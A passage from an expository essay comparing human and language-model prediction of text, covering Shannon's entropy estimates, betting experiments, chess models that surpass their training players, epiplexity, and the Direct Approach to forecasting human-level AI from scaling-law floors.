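| 9 | 67% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

More context cannot make an ideal guesser worse, so the dip in accuracy between 9 and 14 letters is sampling noise. Each row after the first is based on only about a hundred letters.

The upper bound holds for any guesser, but the lower bound requires an ideal one, who always names letters in their true order of probability. A person who gets the order wrong needs more guesses, which raises both bounds. The true entropy could therefore be below 0.6. Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the lower bound was loose enough to offset human mistakes, but did not prove it.

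Shannon also tried the game backwards, with the subject guessing the letter before the ones already known. The subject got 66 of 101 letters on the first guess going backwards and 70 going forwards. That difference is small enough to be chance. If it is real, it comes from the guesser, because the entropy of the text is the same in both directions.

### Betting instead of guessing

In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced the guesses with bets. Their subjects divided an imaginary sum of money among the possible next letters, and the stake on the right letter paid out 27 times its value. If the money has grown by a factor of S after n letters, the entropy estimate is log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S (Tune, 2013, *Information Theory*). Someone who stakes 80% on the right letter multiplies their money by 21.6, which gives 0.32 bits. A language model that gave the letter a probability of 0.8 would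 have the same loss on it.

Bets therefore measure human loss directly, and they show whether a subject was sure of one letter or divided equally among three. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that individual subjects had losses between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per letter, and that a weighted average of everyone's bets had a loss of 1.25. The average did better than the best individual, so even that person could probably have predicted somewhat better.

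A person's loss, like a model's, is only an upper bound on the entropy. Cover and King made a similar point about Shannon's lower figure, calling it a "lower bound to an upper bound".

Their subjects bet on only 75 letters, and the choice of passage matters a lot at that length. *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles* (Kontoyiannis, 1996) used a program that looks for repeated strings to estimate the entropy of five 75-character extracts from Jane Austen, and got values from 1.25 to 1.84 bits per character. Differences between authors remain even in long samples, so English has no single entropy that a scaling law could estimate. With 500,000 characters of each, the estimates were 0.92 for the King James Bible, 1.78 for Austen and 2.12 for James Joyce. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, 2026) used language models to measure texts from children's books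 to modern poetry, and found that entropy rises with the complexity of the text.

### People against language models

In the 1990s, people still predicted text better than machines did. Teahan and Cleary trained a compression program on Jefferson's own writings and all of Malone's six volumes about him except the last chapter of the first volume. The program still needed 1.46 bits per letter on that chapter. Kontoyiannis thought people did better because they understood the meaning of a text and could keep track of it over hundreds of pages. Matching human prediction became a goal for AI, and Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* equated it with solving artificial intelligence. Teahan and Cleary saw no reason machines could not do better than people, since machines can keep more accurate statistics.

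Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people with modern language models in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. Sixty people read random passages of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and guessed the most likely next token before seeing the right one. Across 18,530 guesses, their average accuracy was 29%. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same dataset, and GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with about 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

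Some of the gap exists because people are unfamiliar with tokens. When the team counted only whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably, although this also excluded many rare names that models predict well.

Accuracy doesn't measure how much probability a player would give to the other tokens, so the team also tried to estimate human loss. It is impractical for a person to write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 people compared two tokens at a time. One was the true next token and the other came from GPT-2-small, a 117-million-parameter model. The players rated how likely each was to be the true one, choosing from 11 options between 1% and 99%.

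In principle, such comparisons are enough to recover a probability. If someone thinks the true token is twice as likely as each of two alternatives, and rules out everything else, their probability for it is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Shlegeris and colleagues approximated this sum over the whole vocabulary by sampling alternatives from GPT-2-small.

People did worse than GPT-2-small. The team expected sampling to make losses look too low by at most about 0.5 bits per token, and the differences between people and models were much larger than that. The team did not consider its figure for human loss precise. It came from only 120 positions in the text, some players found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities. People also did worse on the accuracy test, which does not depend on stated probabilities.

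Before this, a commonly cited comparison had people predicting text much better than GPT-3, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of about 12 against 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. Its researchers fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of some small models, then extrapolated far beyond them to estimate human perplexity, without measuring how well anyone predicts text.

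Reading times provide evidence without requiring explicit guesses, since people tend to read predictable words faster. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that as models get better at predicting words, their probabilities at first match human reading times better, but after a certain point match them less well. It suggests that this may be partly because the models remember far more than people do.

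People lost to GPT-2 at prediction even though they write far more coherently than it did. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor needs sensible probabilities for all of them. Predicting web pages also requires a lot of obscure knowledge. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that this may account for some of the models' lead, and that a good next-token predictor could still be poor at planning.

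The models in that experiment are now old. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* measured public models on web pages from August 2026. Pythia models with 162 million parameters, which are similar in size to GPT-Neo-125M and were trained on the same dataset, had an average loss of 0.95 bits per byte. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.48. If people still do no better than a small model, their loss on these pages is at least about twice the entropy. This inference is rough because nobody has tested people on the same pages.

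### Why 0.64 bits per byte is not comparable with Shannon's figures

The next table puts the old and new estimates together.

| Predictor | Text | Unit | Bits per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person guessing, 1951 | Jefferson biography | letter or space | 0.6 to 1.3 (bounds) |
| Best individual gambler, 1978 | 75 letters of the same book | letter or space | 1.29 |
| All gamblers combined, 1978 | same 75 letters | letter or space | 1.25 |
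| Compression program, 1996 | last chapter of the same book | letter or space | 1.46 |
| Kimi-K2-Base, 512 bytes of context | educational web text | byte | 0.64 |
| Extrapolated floor, 512 bytes of context | educational web text | byte | 0.59 |
| Kimi-K2-Base, up to 1,024 tokens of context | August 2026 web pages | byte | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, same context | August 2026 web pages | byte | 0.48 |
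| Extrapolated floor, same context | August 2026 web pages | byte | 0.46 |

Loss depends heavily on the text and context. The same Kimi model has a loss of 0.64 in one row and 0.49 in another. The text alone can make a large difference, since with the same context limit, DeepSeek-V3-Base had a loss of 0.53 bits per byte on the August 2026 pages and 0.62 on web pages from 2019.

Shannon's text had no capitals, digits or punctuation, and a modern model has to predict all of these. When Teahan and Cleary converted ordinary text to Shannon's 27 characters, it compressed about 10% better, so the modern figures are higher than they would be on Shannon's alphabet.

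Entropy estimates fall as the context gets longer. Scheibner and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that in many texts the entropy keeps falling up to at least about 10,000 characters of context, whereas Shannon thought it levelled off at about 100 letters.

The numbers are also of different kinds. Shannon's numbers are bounds calculated from guess counts, 0.64 is a loss that a model achieved, and 0.59 is an extrapolation. The closeness of 0.59 to Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 therefore does not confirm either number.

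The Chinchilla floor is 1.69 nats per token, or about 0.6 bits per character if a token averages four characters. The difference in units makes 1.69 look much higher than anything in the lower half of the table.

### Where the idea of a human ceiling comes from

The habit of treating human performance as the limit probably comes largely from image classification, where researchers long used human error as an estimate of the lowest possible error. Andrew Ng writes in *Machine Learning Yearning* that the best possible error rate for recognising cats in photographs is nearly 0%. People are close to that, so their error rate is a useful guide to how much a classifier could still improve. In another of Ng's examples, an algorithm has an error of 10% and a person 2%. The lowest possible error is then "2% or lower", so at least 8 percentage points of the algorithm's error are avoidable.

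The lowest possible error can be lower than human error, though this is easy to forget. KDnuggets' *How to Improve Machine Learning Algorithms?* (2017), a summary of Ng's teaching, states that the two are usually quite close, especially in natural perception problems, and that learning slows down once an algorithm passes human level. A reader who has learned this could easily assume that a loss curve flattening towards a constant is approaching human level. The terminology adds to the confusion, since *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, a letter by Ng, recommends human performance as a baseline for estimating "irreducible, or Bayes, error".

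If human error on a task is 2%, the lowest possible error is between 0% and 2%, so using human error to estimate it is wrong by at most 2 percentage points. The people guessing tokens for Shlegeris and colleagues were wrong 71% of the time, so the lowest possible error could be anywhere from 0% to 71%. GPT-3 was wrong 44% of the time, so the human figure is at least 27 points too high as an estimate. In the lecture *Understanding human level performance*, Ng recommends this estimate for tasks "that humans can do quite well", which excludes next-token prediction.

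The correct label for a photograph is usually whatever people agree it shows, but the correct next word in a text is the one the writer happened to choose, and other people often cannot guess it.

Readers of scaling laws often confuse three quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the text | Lowest average loss any predictor could reach | At most about 0.48 bits per byte for the August 2026 web pages |
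| Human loss | Average loss when people predict the text | 1.29 to 1.90 bits per letter in the 1978 betting game |
| Human error on a task | Share of answers that people get wrong | 2% in Ng's example |

The irreducible loss in a scaling law is an estimate of the entropy of the text. Human prediction loss is higher, and it depends on who is predicting and how much practice they have had. Human error on a task has no fixed relation to either the entropy or human prediction loss. In 2022, language models already predicted web text better than people did, but Shlegeris and colleagues noted that some people still outperformed them on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Whether a model can become more skilled than the people who wrote its training text is a separate question.

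## Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

A language model lowers its loss by matching the probabilities of the text people wrote, including their mistakes, but it can still perform better than those people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on chess games by players rated below 1000. It played at a rating of about 1450, as long as it nearly always chose the move it assigned the highest probability.

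### The case for a ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities at a competent level. But they argue that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas, because new theorems and technologies are not in existing human data. Training on human ratings has a similar limit, since a model cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They recommend reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions.

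Researchers who study imitation do not usually aim to surpass the expert, according to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) found little discussion of whether human performance is a ceiling for AIs trained to imitate humans.

The argument is stronger with numbers. Suppose a question comes up many times in the training text. Writers answer it correctly 70% of the time, and otherwise they all make the same mistake. The entropy is

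0.7 × ln(1/0.7) + 0.3 × ln(1/0.3) = 0.61 nats per answer.

A perfect predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3. If it samples, picking answers at random with those probabilities, it is wrong 30% of the time, as often as the writers are. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 1.39 nats, more than twice the entropy, and further training would push that probability back towards 0.7.

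With writers of different abilities, the model does not even match the best of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this for k writers who are equally likely to have answered any given question. The perfect predictor's probabilities are then the average of the writers' probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x),

where f_i(y|x) is the probability that writer i gives answer y to question x. The expected score on a test is an average over answers, so the model's expected score is the average of the writers' scores. It cannot be higher than the best writer's.

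### Choosing the most likely answer

The proof assumes that the model samples from its probabilities as they are. People often adjust them with a setting called temperature, τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the probability of the right answer in the example rises from 0.7 to 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84, and at 0.25 it rises to 0.97. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, which in this example is the right one.

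Lowering the temperature works like taking a majority vote among the players the model learned from, and the majority can be right more often than any single player. Doing this does not retrain the model or change its loss on their games.

All of the 0.61 nats in this example come from human error, since the entropy of the answer would be zero if every writer answered correctly. In real text, human error is only one source of the floor. A model whose loss is exactly at the floor can still answer correctly every time, because the right answer may be obvious even when the writer's answer is hard to predict.

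### Ratings above the cap

Zhang and colleagues drew on a dataset of about a billion games played on Lichess, a free online chess server, from January to October 2023. They made three versions of it, with maximum player ratings of 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the written record of each game one character at a time, and gave them no board, rules or player ratings.

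Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine. The team had rated these levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142 by having them play other programs on Lichess. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the model with a cap of 1000 reached about 1450 and the model with a cap of 1300 reached about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player with a 450-point advantage scores about 93% of the available points. Both models surpassed their caps only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts. The model with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its cap.

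To see where the improvement came from, the team analysed 100 games that the 1000-cap model played against the weakest Stockfish level. For every move the model made at low temperature, they sampled 100 moves from it in the same position at a temperature of 1, and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. The gain was small in most positions but more than 5 percentage points in some. This fits the explanation that weak players move reasonably well until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways, so a blunder is rarely the most likely move.

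Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500-cap model failed because its players' mistakes were less varied. A player rated 1000 may play much like a player rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than random errors. To check, they measured the entropy of players' moves in common positions. It was highest in the 1000-cap games and lowest in the 1500-cap games. The measure covers mostly openings and endgames, because after about move 16 most positions occur only once.

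The entropy figures fit their explanation, but both successful models ended up near 1500, which may instead be about the limit for a model of this size that isn't given the board position. Training the same model on games by players rated up to 2000 would help distinguish between these explanations. If it played well above 1500, model size would not be the obstacle.

The entropy comparison also shows that the floor indicates little about skill. In the positions the team measured, the weakest players' moves were the hardest to predict and so had the highest floor. Yet the model trained on those players' games surpassed its cap by the most.

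Zhang and colleagues also tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved their scores. This supports the idea that low temperature removes errors in language too, but the team did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text. They also do not present the chess result as evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. The chess models reached a rating of 1500, far below that of a strong human player, by making fewer of the mistakes in their data.

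### Varied mistakes and shared mistakes

A majority vote fails if most voters make the same mistake. The table shows four ways that writers might answer a question, and how often a perfect predictor would be right at different temperatures.

| Writers' answers | Entropy (nats) | Right at τ = 1 | Right at τ = 0.5 | Right as τ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, 30% share one mistake | 0.61 | 70% | 84% | 100% |
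| 70% right, three mistakes at 10% each | 0.94 | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| 40% right, six mistakes at 10% each | 1.75 | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| 40% right, 60% share one mistake | 0.67 | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model give the most common answer more often. That answer is the right one when most writers are wrong but their errors are split among six different mistakes. If they all make the same mistake, the model does worse than the writers. Entropy is much lower when the mistake is shared, so a lower irreducible loss can go with worse answers.

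Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe three ways in which a model can outperform everyone who wrote its training data. They tested each by fine-tuning small language models on invented facts that simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places.

The majority-vote effect has been called skill denoising. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

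Skill selection can work even when most people share a misconception, if experts write more about what they know. Imagine ten specialists in ten fields. Each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 20% of the time elsewhere, and everyone who gets a question wrong gives the same wrong answer. On an exam covering every field equally, each specialist would score 27%. If they all wrote equally about everything, 27% of the answers in the text would be right, and the most likely answer would be the misconception. But if each field's specialist wrote 80% of the text about that field, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the answers would be right.

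A model trained on that text would score 76% at a temperature of 1, nearly three times any specialist's score. The proof of the ceiling does not apply here because it assumes that each writer is equally likely to answer any question. Choosing the most likely answer would raise the score to 100%. In the experiments, models trained on experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts reached near-perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

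A predictor can also use the preceding text to judge who is writing. Suppose half the writers in the original example are careful and right 95% of the time, and the other half are careless and right 45% of the time, which gives the 70% average. If the context shows which kind of writer it is, the average entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.44 nats. The model's most likely answer is then right after a careful writer's text but wrong after a careless writer's, where lowering the temperature does not help. A model that predicts better also imitates careless people better. Answer quality therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

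Abreu and colleagues' remaining category, skill generalization, covers questions that no single expert can answer. For example, one expert might know where a person works and another might know which city that employer is in, but neither knows which city the person's employer is in. After training on 80,000 examples of such two-step facts that a single expert did know, the model got 34% of the new combinations right, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%. The model got more than 60% right when it wrote out the intermediate step, but some expert already knew the fact needed for each step. The evidence for generalization is therefore weaker than for the other two categories. The taxonomy also leaves out the discovery of entirely new skills.

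Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest where nobody has the right answer. They note that a model trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one from 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. In a 2026 WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver imagines a language model released in a world where people believe the Earth is flat. Neither a majority vote nor a search for the right expert would correct the model, and Silver argues that it would keep the belief unless it could interact with the world.

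This argument is convincing about what the model would answer if asked the Earth's shape. But such a world might also have ships' logs that record sailing times and the positions of stars, and a model that used a round Earth to calculate these could have a lower loss on the logs. Training would then reward the model for representing the Earth as round when predicting the logs and calling it flat when asked.

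### When predicting is harder than writing

The ships' logs are an instance of a more general argument. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on AI risk, argues that predicting a text may take abilities that writing it did not. A scientist can report the results of an experiment by copying them down, but predicting them requires understanding the experiment. Predicting which mistake a person will make takes insight that making the mistake does not. People also spend hours on text that a model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

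Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. One can write a line by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but predicting the factors from the product is much harder. If each prime has 300 digits and the smaller one always comes first, the product determines both, so the entropy of the factors given the product is zero. But a predictor that cannot factor the product must spread its probability over an enormous number of primes, and its loss on the first factor is more than 650 nats.

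This refutes the idea that the training task stops getting harder at human level, which *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes as a common argument. Yudkowsky also wrote that the task is "harder than being an actual human". One commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* objected that human brains also predict, since they try to anticipate sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the post only to answer people who think imitating human text cannot make a model smarter than the text.

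Another commenter saw no reason to think that language models of a realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, would ever predict well enough for this to matter. Yudkowsky agrees that such models will not learn to factor large numbers. The argument shows that training continues to reward better prediction beyond human level, but it does not show how far a real model will get.

There is some experimental evidence that models can learn methods that the source of their data never used. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that a model trained to minimise loss can end up as a more complex program than the one that produced its data. To measure this, they consider all the programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

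length of P in bits + expected value of log₂(1/P(X)).

The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure a predictor with limited computing power can learn from it. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that such a predictor still cannot predict. The list of primes has high time-bounded entropy even though the ordinary entropy of the factors is zero.

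One experiment started with a row of 32 random zeros and ones. A simple rule updated every cell four times, based on the cell and its two neighbours. The model saw the starting row with the first few cells missing and had to predict the final row. The program that made the data only had to apply the rule, while the model also had to work out which values of the missing cells fitted the part of the final row it had already seen. With h cells missing, the model's loss settled at h bits, which is the entropy. The compute needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, and the estimated epiplexity also grew.

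In another experiment, a model was trained on sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol's probability depended only on the one before. The model was given part of the table of probabilities, and it learned to use those entries and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Its final loss matched that of a predictor that does both, although the program that generated the sequences did no estimation.

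Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery. An author can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, while a reader has to reason from the clues to predict the name.

The extra complexity exists because computing power is limited. With unlimited computation, a predictor could run the generating program on every possible hidden input and check which ones fit the data, so it would not need to be much longer than the generator. The experiments used small artificial systems, and neither they nor Yudkowsky's examples show that a model trained only on human text becomes better than people at science or mathematics. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, and that this structure may not be useful for a particular task.

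One of their tests, which again uses Lichess games, shows how such structure can help. They wrote each game both with the moves before the final position and with the position before the moves. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but inferring the moves from the position is hard, so with enough compute the position-first data had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. They then fine-tuned models trained on each version for two new tasks. The models did equally well at chess puzzles, but the position-first model was significantly better at judging which side was ahead. A floor fitted to the position-first data would probably also be higher, although both versions contain the same games.

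## Forecasting human-level AI from the distance to the floor

The closer a model's loss is to the entropy of human text, the more text someone has to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, turned this into a forecasting method called the Direct Approach. They calculated how small the reducible loss must be for a model to pass as a human expert over, say, the length of a scientific paper, and used the Chinchilla formula to estimate the compute this would take. They present this estimate as a rough upper bound, since an AI could match an expert without writing like one.

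Barnett made a simpler forecast in 2021 by extending the trend in perplexity to an estimate of human-level perplexity. In a later blog post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett explained that this had in effect equated human level with the entropy of text, which is E in the Chinchilla formula and which a model would need infinite compute to reach. Human level therefore had to be somewhere above E, and the Direct Approach is an attempt to work out how far.

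### Evidence per token

Imagine an ideal judge who reads a text one token at a time. The author is either a person or a model, with equal probability, and the judge knows exactly how likely each would be to write any given token. Every token multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. Here is the calculation for "She put the kettle on", again with made-up numbers:

| Next token | Human probability | Model probability | Ratio | Odds that a human wrote it |
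|---|---|---|---|---|
| put | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 1.20 to 1 |
| the | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.14 to 1 |
| kettle | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.50 | 1.71 to 1 |
| on | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 1.78 to 1 |

Logarithms turn this product into a sum, in which each token x adds ln(p(x)/q(x)), where p is the human probability and q the model's. If a human wrote the text, the average of this quantity is Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), which is the KL divergence, or loss minus entropy. So if E equals the entropy, the reducible loss is the average evidence per token. The running total goes up and down, but on average it reaches odds of r to 1 after about

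ln r / (L − E) tokens.

For odds of 100 to 1, ln r is 4.61. Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats per token under DeepMind's published constants and 0.16 under the later refit, so an ideal judge would need about 18 or 29 tokens, respectively. Barnett and Besiroglu use a formula that also allows for wrong verdicts, but at this level of confidence it changes the answer by less than a token.

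If the model wrote the text, the average evidence is Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)), which the loss does not measure. This can be very different from the average over human text, although *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Yuxi Liu, 2024) assumes that the two are about equal once the model is close enough to the human. Suppose a model gives 1% of its probability to tokens that no person would write, and otherwise matches people perfectly. Its reducible loss is only 0.01 nats, so the formula gives about 460 tokens for odds of 100 to 1. But the model's own writing would contain an impossible token about once every 100 tokens, and a single one is enough for the judge to identify the model. Nuño Sempere's *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) raises a similar objection, using the example of image models whose pictures usually look convincing but sometimes have badly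 drawn hands.

The derivation also assumes that language is stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistics are the same throughout a text and that one very long text is representative of all texts. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language doesn't meet these conditions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A proposed method for forecasting AI* argued that the assumption probably makes the forecasts too early, because real text depends on events in the world that the model has no access to.

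### From a sentence to a scientific paper

Barnett and Besiroglu call the number of samples a judge needs the model's k-performance. Suppose a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to tell a chess program from another grandmaster. Most games end before then, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, or better. For text, they compare k-performance with the length of a tweet, a blog post, a scientific paper or a book.

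Human judges need more tokens than an ideal judge to reach the same conclusion. The Direct Approach represents this by dividing the evidence from each token by a constant, the slowdown factor, so a judge with a slowdown of 10 needs ten times as many tokens. Nobody has measured this factor properly. In a poll at Epoch AI, the median estimate was 53, and estimates ranged from about 10 (15th percentile) to 290 (85th percentile).

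Liu made a rough estimate from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after seeing what Liu estimated to be 30 to 50 tokens, which works out to about 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. According to the Chinchilla formula, an ideal judge would have gotten 0.14 nats per token if the partner was GPT-4, so the slowdown was a factor of 5 to 14. However, the game used several different models, and GPT-4 had been post-trained to chat, so a formula for pretraining loss may not describe how far its messages were from human ones.

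The average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. The next table shows the compute a model needs to write that much before a judge reaches odds of 10 to 1. It assumes the best division of compute between model size and data.

| Slowdown factor | Reducible loss required (nats) | Compute, original constants | Compute, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
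| 1 (ideal judge) | 0.0004 | 3 × 10^41 FLOP | 2 × 10^38 FLOP |
| 10 | 0.004 | 1 × 10^35 FLOP | 4 × 10^32 FLOP |
| 50 | 0.021 | 3 × 10^30 FLOP | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |

The estimates vary so much because reducible loss falls slowly with compute. Doubling the length over which a model can pass as human takes about 90 times as much compute under the original constants and about 50 times under the refit. Passing as human over a book of 100,000 tokens would take ten million to a hundred million times as much compute as over a paper.

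Worse judges make the target easier to reach, but only because they miss more of the model's faults. Under the original constants, raising the slowdown from 10 to 50 cuts the required compute by a factor of more than 30,000. Sempere also doubts that the slowdown is constant, since judges who know they are slow could correct for it, and suspects that people sometimes treat evidence against a conclusion as evidence for it.

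### Forecasts of compute, dates and cost

Barnett chose a slowdown factor by asking how long a text Chinchilla could write while reasoning coherently. If it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post, the factor would be between 10 and 50. From this kind of reasoning, Barnett took 10^40 FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did if widely deployed, and 10^30 to 10^35 as a central estimate, using 2022 algorithms.

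Epoch AI's interactive model, released in May 2023, combined the compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress. Its default inputs initially gave a median arrival date of 2036. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar) replaced some of these inputs with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median moved to 2052 with the experts' inputs and to 2065 with those of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The biggest cause of the difference was the expected growth in spending on training runs, which was 34% to 91% a year in Epoch AI's version and 6% to 20% across the two tournament groups. The expected rate of algorithmic progress mattered almost as much.

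Epoch AI later revised the model, and the median became 2029. The method gives an upper bound, and one revision tried to correct for this by multiplying each exponent's distance from 25 by 5/7, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP became 10^30. Epoch AI cautioned that the output was an extrapolation and not its authors' overall view.

Liu used the same scaling law in January 2024 and reached a very different conclusion. With a slowdown of 10, GPT-4 would pass as human for about 150 words. A model that could pass for a 4,000-word paper, which is 27 times as long, would take about two billion times as much compute to train. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, the new model would cost $2 × 10^16, or about 200 years of world output. Even if the world spent half its output on the project and that output grew by 2% a year, the training would take until 2133. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI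 would not be a scaled-up GPT and would need something more, such as better data or a better architecture.

Unlike Epoch AI's calculation, Liu's leaves out future improvements in hardware and algorithms. It also depends heavily on the original Chinchilla constants. Repeating it with the refitted constants that Besiroglu and others published three months later lowers the cost from about 200 years of world output to about one year.

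### How far the curve has to reach

Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so a forecast of 10^35 FLOP extends the curve to more than a hundred billion times as much compute. Under the original constants, using that compute optimally would require about 3 × 10^18 tokens. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023), an essay written as a debate, the sceptic estimates that this is about 100,000 times more data than is available. The formula also describes loss on one mixture of text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that clear scaling laws exist only for a fixed distribution of pretraining data, and that people apply them more widely than the evidence justifies.

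An even bigger problem is that E has to match the entropy almost exactly. With a slowdown of 10, passing as human for the length of a paper requires a reducible loss of 0.004 nats, while the floors in the original fit and the refit differ by 0.12. Suppose the true entropy is 0.01 nats below E because the networks miss some long-range pattern at every scale. A judge with a slowdown of 10 would then need only about 2,300 tokens, less than half a paper, to reach odds of 10 to 1, however much compute went into training. The supposed upper bound on compute would therefore not exist. Barnett acknowledged in the comments on the LessWrong post that real models probably would not converge on the entropy, partly because their context windows are limited.

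One commenter asked why loss should be informative about human-level reasoning when GPT models already predict tokens better than people do. Barnett answered that the Direct Approach depends on whether people can tell long outputs apart and has almost nothing to do with how well they predict text.

### Passing as a scientist

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model were worse than the experts at something, its work would differ from theirs, and a good enough judge could use the difference to tell them apart. This argument is convincing when the faults are visible in the text, as with a proof that contains a mistake or a program that does not compile.

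The argument is less convincing for experiments. A model could invent measurements that follow the same distribution as real ones, and even an ideal judge could not tell from the text that the paper was fake, though its results would be worthless. Another commenter on LessWrong similarly argued that most science requires looking at the world. Barnett agreed, and said the aim was to predict when models could reason reliably over long sequences, an ability that might not be enough to transform science or the economy.

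The choice of text to measure also matters, because a model might lower its average loss by getting better at web pages that have nothing to do with science. Barnett had no scaling data for scientific papers and hoped someone would collect it.

### Ability without indistinguishability

Even where indistinguishable text would be sufficient for human-level performance, it is not necessary. Barnett and Besiroglu note that a program can be very good at Go and still be easy to tell from a human player. Similarly, the chess models trained on weak players became stronger but less like those players when they always chose the most likely move.

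For this reason, Barnett and Besiroglu call their compute estimate a "(soft) upper bound". It is soft because its inputs are uncertain and because someone may find a way to automate the work that takes less compute than imitating people. Barnett wrote that the bound might be so far above the real requirement that it would be "fairly useless", and thought the method would most likely be useless for forecasting transformative AI. Epoch AI, by contrast, thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models of this kind remained dominant.

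If 10^35 FLOP is an upper bound on the compute needed for an AI that can write a scientific paper, a shortage of data for a run that size does not show that such an AI is out of reach. The sceptic in Patel's essay treats the figure as a requirement, stating that "we'll need" 10^35 FLOP, and concludes that there is far too little data.

Models became useful for long tasks well before reaching the floor. The strongest base model in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* had a loss of 0.48 bits per byte on web pages from August 2026, compared with an extrapolated floor of 0.46. If that floor is right, an ideal judge would reach odds of 100 to 1 after about 330 bytes (roughly 55 words). Because both losses are rounded, the figure could be anywhere from 220 to 660 bytes, which is still no more than a paragraph. Yet Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting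 billions it isn't enough* (2026) reports that current models can carry out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight.

These models have also had post-training, which can reward them for completing a task whether or not they do it as a person would. Their success is therefore good evidence that models can complete long tasks without producing text indistinguishable from a person's, but it does not show how much compute imitation alone would need. Loss is also only a loose guide to performance on particular tasks.

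## Fitted floors that are not entropy: sparse autoencoders and training on limited data

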